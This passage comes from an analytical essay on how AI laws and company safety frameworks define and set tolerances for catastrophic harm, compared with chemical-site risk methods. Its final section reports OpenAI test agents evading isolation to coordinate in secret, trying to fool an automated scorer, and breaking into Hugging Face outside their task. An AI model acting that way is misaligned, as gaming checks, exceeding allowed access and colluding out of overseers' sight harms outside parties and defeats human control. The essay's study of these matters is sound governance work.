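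The omission matters less than it would at HSE, because these laws don't set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The definition of harm mainly determines what the framework has to cover. The company chooses its own thresholds, so under these provisions it could openly accept a high risk and still comply. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about its risks faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

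It also helps to decide what a company must report. Both states define a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering it in California and within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that it happened in New York. Harm from a catastrophic risk is one kind. The others are:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury;
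- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Theft or loss of control of a model is reportable if it injures one person, even if the injury is only a broken finger. If a model instead helps somebody make a nerve agent that kills 40 people, the developer might not have to report the attack, because it involved neither theft nor loss of control and hurt no more than 50 people. But the wording also allows a regulator to argue that the attack came from a risk that might have killed more than 50, and that the risk had therefore materialised.

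A serious failure may kill or injure nobody. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. There are no known injuries, so the breach could be a critical safety incident only if the damage passed $1 billion or the clause on deception applied.

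### Two definitions at OpenAI and none at Anthropic

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). It describes the harm it covers as "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses from a single incident, which omits the serious injuries included in California's definition. OpenAI also states that the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, so the omission doesn't reduce its legal duties. However, an employee who relied only on the shorter description would overlook an incident with 10 deaths and 200 serious injuries.

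OpenAI's older and more ambitious document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as the death or "grave injury" of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explained that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. The framework does not define "grave". "Economic damage" is broader than property damage and could include lost wages and trade.

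Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives no figures to define it. Its examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses California's thresholds in separate documents.

The table applies these definitions to the three invented gas releases from the comparison of injury weights, assuming that an AI model helped to cause each one and that property damage was small. The sulphur dioxide killed 41 people and seriously injured 192, the hydrogen fluoride killed 711 and seriously injured 58, and the irritant gas gave 20,000 people a cough.

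| Definition | People | Money | Releases that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Sulphur dioxide and hydrogen fluoride |
| OpenAI's governance framework (short version) | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property | Hydrogen fluoride |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | None |
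| Anthropic's policy | No figure | No figure | Almost certainly none |

The two states treat the first two releases alike and ignore the third, which was also the result with the dangerous dose. None of the four definitions weights injuries or sets a yearly limit.

Anthropic does give a benchmark for new chemical or biological weapons. It is concerned about those that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". British regulators also used Canvey Island as a benchmark, and derived one figure for deaths and another for casualties. The pandemic is much harder to reduce to a number, since it killed millions, left others with long illnesses, and closed schools and businesses around the world. Anthropic doesn't specify which of these consequences a weapon would have to match.

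### Measuring the model instead of the harm

In practice, both companies base their decisions on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. A model reaches High for biology if it can give somebody with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making certain biological threats without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical.

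In HSE's terms, this measures hazard, not risk. It is like the quantity of chlorine above which a site needs a permit. That quantity is a sensible trigger for a closer look, but HSE's analysts must still work out how often the tank might leak and who lives nearby.

The governance framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for campaigns to manipulate people. Its Tier 2 and Tier 3 for biological weapons have practically the same wording as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, and the tiers for cyberattacks are also very close. Yet the governance framework's harm definition starts just above 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework's starts at 2,000 or more deaths and grave injuries, if "thousands" has its ordinary meaning. This fortyfold difference in the number of victims has barely changed the capabilities that trigger safeguards.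 At a chemical site, by contrast, changing the definition of harm moves the lines on the map. At Pape and Nussey's hypothetical chlorine plant, it moved them by several hundred metres. The casualty figures in OpenAI's documents seem to help it choose which subjects to cover, but seem to have little effect beyond that.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, reports the company's conclusion that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI based this on Astra's ability, with the right tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It didn't need to estimate how many people such attacks would hurt.

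A company can test a model against a capability threshold before anyone is harmed, but the test works only if the company measures the capability correctly. OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it wasn't monitoring the model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. It was still using the existing version when it assessed Astra two weeks later.

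OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also adds safety margins, and has treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. But OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable probability, so an outsider can't check whether a decision followed the rule.

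Under Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This test is relative, so the added risk it allows depends on the starting risk. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in a million, doubling it adds 1 in a million. If the chance is 1 in 100, a 10% increase adds 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times as much. HSE's limits don't have this problem because they are absolute.

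The first version of Anthropic's policy came closer to an absolute limit. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, it set out the measures needed to keep catastrophic risk at "an acceptable level", and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't take them in time. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to meet such a standard regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if only careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now publishes reports that assess the overall risk from its models and consider whether the benefits justify it.

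Both companies use some numbers. Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a doubling of the rate of progress, and explains how to calculate it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that lets the company make one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Both companies have records of their own past progress to compare with, but no comparable record of catastrophes.

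Google DeepMind also uses capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for weapons or cyberattacks if its help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Expected" harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, which is how the rail industry calculates its yearly risk. The definitions of these levels don't give a number for the size or the probability.

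### When one death is enough

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a far lower threshold for reporting. As adopted, it treats an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to one person's health. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count. Because one casualty is enough, applying the threshold doesn't require weighting injuries against deaths.

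The Act does distinguish between these harms in its deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. The company that supplies the system generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 if somebody has died and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. These deadlines rank incidents by urgency, so the shorter one for infrastructure probably doesn't mean that the Act treats a power cut as worse than a death.

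For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act refers to "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on public health, safety or society as a whole. It gives no casualty figure. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models asks companies to set their own measurable risk tiers and explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's three tiers are its response to that request. Companies may use probability estimates in their tiers, but the code sets no maximum yearly chance of harm.

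Researchers who record AI incidents have gone a little further in grading them. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, distinguished an AI incident from a "serious AI incident", which it defined in much the same way as the EU. It ranked an "AI disaster" above both, defining it as one that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. By that definition, 60 casualties could be a disaster in a remote town but only a serious incident in London.

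The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has used a five-grade severity scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The grades run from negligible to critical. An incident that injures people without killing anyone is moderate, one that kills or gravely injures a few people is severe, and one that kills many is critical. The grades also cover damage to property and civil liberties, so researchers can rate different kinds of harm on one scale.

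Neither the OECD nor the Georgetown researchers gave their grades numerical weights. With the Georgetown scale, a researcher can count severe incidents each year and see whether they are rising. But if severe incidents fall from six to four while moderate ones rise from 50 to 90, the scale can't show whether the year was better or worse.

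## Which approach suits AI harm tolerance criteria?

A limit like HSE's needs a measurable exposure, evidence of the mix of harm that exposure does to a group of people, and an estimate of how often it happens. HSE has a version of each for chlorine, but for AI it isn't even obvious what the exposure is.

### What could take the place of the dose?

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the easiest candidate to measure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered it too weak a guide to harm to decide whether a company may release a model. They would use it only to identify models that need closer scrutiny, as California does with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They thought a model's capabilities were a better guide, though harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how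 well society has prepared.

Capability is the nearest thing to a dose in current AI practice, but it is a property of the model rather than something a person receives. A model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent without anyone having been exposed to one. Capability thresholds are more like HSE's early protection approach, in which staff chose a foreseeable accident and fixed a separation distance without calculating a frequency. Similarly, a developer chooses a dangerous ability and fixes the safeguards for it. HSE did, however, calculate how far the harm from its chosen accident would reach.

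*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scale of methods devised by the risk analyst Paté-Cornell. At Level 1, an analyst only identifies the worst case. At Level 5, the analyst draws a family of curves showing how likely each amount of harm is and how certain those likelihoods are. The protection approach and most capability thresholds are near the bottom of this scale.

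HSE's practice suggests identifying the dose at the point where harm reaches people. If attackers use AI to shut down an electricity grid, the exposure is hours without power. For a chatbot, it might be hours of a certain kind of conversation. Researchers could study what those exposures do to people without knowing anything about the model. The AI affects how often the exposure happens and how many people it reaches, just as the state of the pipework affects how often chlorine escapes but not what the gas does to the lungs.

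This is an inference from chemical sites, not a proposal from the AI literature, and it works better for some harms than others. Electricity companies know who lost power and for how long. A chatbot company can also count hours of use, but time alone would be a poor measure of dose, because an hour of homework help is very different from an hour of encouraging a delusion.

### Estimating a yearly risk

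Someone has to estimate how often each exposure will happen. Koessler and colleagues proposed "risk thresholds", which limit the likelihood of a stated harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage.

"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because capability tests are much more reliable than risk estimates. HSE's planning table works similarly, since its yes-or-no advice is based on yearly risk limits.

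One argument Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds is that a company that sets its threshold in advance can't so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the threshold also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggested asking different assessors about each step of an attack, such as obtaining a biological agent and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate.

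Researchers have since worked out how to make such estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the risk from deliberate attacks into four numbers and multiplied them:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each try a certain kind of cyberattack five times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 30, the attempts per group to six, the success rate to 3% and the cost per success to $60 million, the expected damage rises to $324 million a year. The expected damage more than triples even though none of the four numbers rises by more than half.

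Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate how AI would change each number. They ask security experts to assume that a particular task is the hardest an AI model can reliably do, and to estimate how likely criminals with that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. A simulation combines the results, including the experts' uncertainty.

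The benchmark score then works rather like a toxic load in a probit, since an analyst can read a likelihood off it. But HSE's toxic gas curves are based mostly on animal deaths, while the AI likelihoods are based on expert judgement. To check these judgements, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities and asked one expert to review the full set. He objected to all three false figures. The test was small, and an expert may be able to spot false figures without knowing the correct ones.

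Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. With AI as it stood in October 2025, the expected yearly loss rose in seven of them and fell in two. The falls may be partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Human experts were scarce, so the researchers used AI systems for most of the estimates. The AI estimates sometimes had a narrower range than the original figures, which lowered the average.

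For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the researchers also consulted nine human experts, whose estimates of the increase in risk were higher than the AI systems' estimates, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. The researchers called their results illustrative and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argued that publishing numbers helps experts see exactly where they disagree. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about this work, guessed that asking security experts directly for the yearly risk would give better answers than estimating it step by step.

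GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates both the chance of damage above a threshold and the total damage. A worm is a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, and the study covers those that damage data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. GovAI asked experts what would happen if AI that could help build such worms became widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, while their median for total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Like a dangerous dose, the first estimate does not distinguish a $10 billion attack from a $100 billion one, whereas the second includes all the damage. Both estimates are very uncertain because few experts took part.

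### How much risk would be tolerable?

A risk estimate can't settle a decision until somebody chooses a limit. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. Companies have also been vague about their limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework zero for quantifying risk tolerance because it described that tolerance only as "severe harm".

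*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) offers a sample limit of no more than a 10% chance per year that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That is 500 times the yearly chance HSE allows for an accident that kills 50 people. But the sample doesn't define "damage", which could mean a blackout that kills hundreds or a pumping station that stops for an afternoon, so nobody can tell whether 10% is reckless or strict.

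*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits for misuse on expected harm, and separating the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds. The starting point for that comparison is hard to choose. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, the risk after ten models is 2.6 times the original, although no single release looked alarming. HSE's contours avoid this problem by showing the whole risk from a site.

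According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries have mostly copied their limits from each other. The yearly chance they accept of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must have a chance of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. An OECD post with the same title, about the AI Action Summit, put the words "Beware the analogy" before its discussion of such figures.

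The public may still expect AI to have a safety record close to aviation's. In the University of Queensland's *Australia's AI safety gap* (2026), a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which kills about 150 people a year. The researchers calculated that the risk from AI, based on experts' estimates, is at least 4,000 times higher, which they compared to five airliners crashing every day.

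That would mean an average of about 600,000 deaths a year. A yearly chance of about 1 in 13,000 that AI kills everyone on Earth gives the same average, although in most years nobody would die. A limit on average deaths isn't enough, because a society could learn from each daily crash but not from a single catastrophe that killed everyone.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) covered 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes need different types of threshold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported that experts at a meeting also preferred flexibility. It favoured numerical tiers linking capabilities to expected harm, with systematic descriptions where numbers don't work.

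### The case for each way of counting

Counting only deaths lets a regulator compare AI with chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors. But the limits in those industries differ by a factor of up to 100,000 for the same number of deaths, so the comparison doesn't establish which limit AI should have. Counting deaths is more useful for comparing one AI danger with another, as long as both mainly kill people.

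A single threshold that covers death and serious injury is almost as easy to state, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how many injuries equal a death. Like California's definition, though, it treats 51 victims and a billion alike. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting several thresholds for the number of victims, such as 50, 5,000 and 500,000, with a lower permitted frequency at each higher threshold. That would be a simple version of the FN curve that HSE and others use for large accidents.

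Weighting can account for slight harm to a very large number of people, which matters for products with hundreds of millions of users. It also gives a company a figure to compare with the cost of a safeguard. Shipping regulators have also estimated how much benefit to society would justify the risk of one death, using airline revenue as a guide. Koessler and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI, since a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

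The exchange rates are also harder to find for AI than for the railway. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five grades of severity for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, invasion of privacy and damage to democracy. The paper asked how many deaths would be equivalent to the systematic suppression of voters, and acknowledged that such comparisons involve many difficult judgements. A shared scale still requires these judgements, because putting two harms in the same grade treats them as roughly equal.

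Separate limits for each type of harm avoid weighing votes against deaths in a single sum. Koessler and colleagues suggested that regulators could set different thresholds for deaths, injuries and economic damage, starting with harms that are easy to measure. However, risks just below several limits can add up to a large total.

The US rules for rocket launches offer a way to deal with part of this problem. Regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A launch with a risk of 40 in a million from debris and 10 from each of the others would have failed the old rule, but it passes the new one with a total of 60.

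Adding the three risks doesn't require an exchange rate as long as they are risks of the same kind of harm. An AI regulator could likewise keep a separate limit for deaths and count deaths from cyberattacks, weapons and accidents towards it.

### Three test cases

The choice between these approaches matters more for some AI harms than others. Suppose that AI contributes to three invented dangers:

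- Once in ten years, attackers cut off a city's electricity for several days in winter. This leads to 30 deaths, 400 serious injuries or illnesses and 5,000 slight ones.
- Every year, a chatbot with 100 million users causes 10 deaths and 500 mental health crises that need hospital treatment. Another 2 million users feel anxious or lonely for a few weeks because of it.
- Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people, makes 200 million seriously ill and gives a billion a mild illness.

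The table shows the average yearly harm, using the railway's old weight of 0.1 for a serious injury. The last row replaces the weight of 0.001 for slight harm with 1/7,000, the weight for minor cuts and bruises implied by people's answers in Britain's 1991 road survey.

| Measure | Power cut | Chatbot | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 3 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Deaths and serious injuries, counted equally | 43 | 510 | 30,000 |
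| Fatality equivalents, slight harm at 0.001 | 7.5 | 2,060 | 12,100 |
| Fatality equivalents, slight harm at 1/7,000 | 7.1 | 346 | 12,014 |

The order is the same in every row, but the size of the gaps varies. The pandemic is 1,000 times as bad as the chatbot if only deaths count, and about six times as bad with the higher weight for slight harm. A government dividing a safety budget between them would therefore get very different advice depending on the weighting used.

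Of the cases, the power cut best suits a dangerous dose. The attack kills people only indirectly, because a ventilator at home stops working or they can't heat their flat, and some of them might have died that week anyway. Koessler and colleagues suggested asking whether the harm would have happened without the model, but thought a limit might also need to exclude indirect effects, and admitted that the distinction can be unclear.

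A regulator could use an exposure threshold to avoid arguing over each death. For example, it could count everyone who loses power for more than 48 hours in winter and use records of past power cuts to estimate how that affects an ordinary population. Murray and colleagues include attacks on infrastructure in their cyberattack scenarios, but they measure the harm in dollars, so their totals don't show how many people would die.

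For the chatbot, the total depends almost entirely on the weight given to slight harm. If a few weeks of loneliness count for only one five-millionth of a death, the minimum that Norcross's argument supports for a day-long headache, the total falls to about 60. Separate limits for each level of harm show the problem more clearly. Each user's yearly risk is 0.1 cpm for death, 5 cpm for a crisis that needs hospital treatment and 20,000 cpm for the milder harm.

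Under the New South Wales limits for homes near chemical plants, the first two figures would pass and the third would be 400 times the limit for irritation. A regulator shouldn't copy that limit, since people choose to use a chatbot and many may feel better for it. But the three figures show something the totals don't show, which is that the chatbot rarely does serious harm and often does slight harm.

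The figures would be hard to obtain. Among 100 million people, many will have a crisis in any year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use it. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time. Ziosi and colleagues warned that capability thresholds are a poor fit for harms that a model's performance doesn't reveal. For example, tests for dangerous knowledge wouldn't show whether a model makes its users miserable.

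For the pandemic, the choice of weights hardly matters, because including injuries raises the total only from 10,000 to about 12,000, while the estimated likelihood could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It matters more whether the limit covers risk to each person or to society as a whole. Among eight billion people, each person's yearly chance of dying in this pandemic is only 1.25 cpm, far below HSE's upper limit of 100 cpm for the public. A limit on individual risk alone would therefore permit a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 million deaths.

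Limits on societal risk go to the other extreme. A regulator who scaled HSE's limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years in proportion to the number of deaths would allow this pandemic once in 10 billion years, not far short of the age of the universe. The Dutch nuclear industry allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, and each tenfold increase in deaths divides the permitted frequency by 100. That rule would allow the pandemic only once in 10 billion billion years.

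No developer could show that its model met either limit. Koessler and colleagues noted that risk estimates are especially unreliable for rare, very large events, and Murray and colleagues said their own method probably underestimates total harm when much of it comes from rare disasters. For such events, a regulator would have to rely mostly on rules about capabilities and safeguards, though a limit on deaths would still help it decide how strict those rules should be.

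### A break-in with no casualties

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

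OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a system for installing software. They used it as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, and about 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

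The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they described those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

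Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from the break-in, so it scores zero under all four ways of counting casualties. The event was serious largely because hundreds of agents had cooperated against an outside company without their developer noticing, but a financial limit would record only the cost of the damage and repairs.

The break-in also shows a weakness in using capability as the dose, because a test of one agent would miss what agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

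At a chemical works, a large leak that blows away from the houses is a near miss. It hurts nobody, but an analyst would use it to revise the estimate of how often the plant leaks. Koessler and colleagues recommended collecting data on near misses in AI for the same purpose.

Even one event can be informative. Suppose a developer estimated that its agents would break into another company once in 1,000 years. The chance of a break-in during the first three years would be only about 0.3%, so if one happened, the estimated frequency would almost certainly be too low.

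Industrial practice therefore suggests keeping a separate record of failures of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. A regulator could grade each failure by how many agents took part, whether they reached systems outside the company and how long the developer took to notice. The Hugging Face break-in would be recorded as a failure in which about 700 agents took part, outside systems were reached and the developer took a week to notice.
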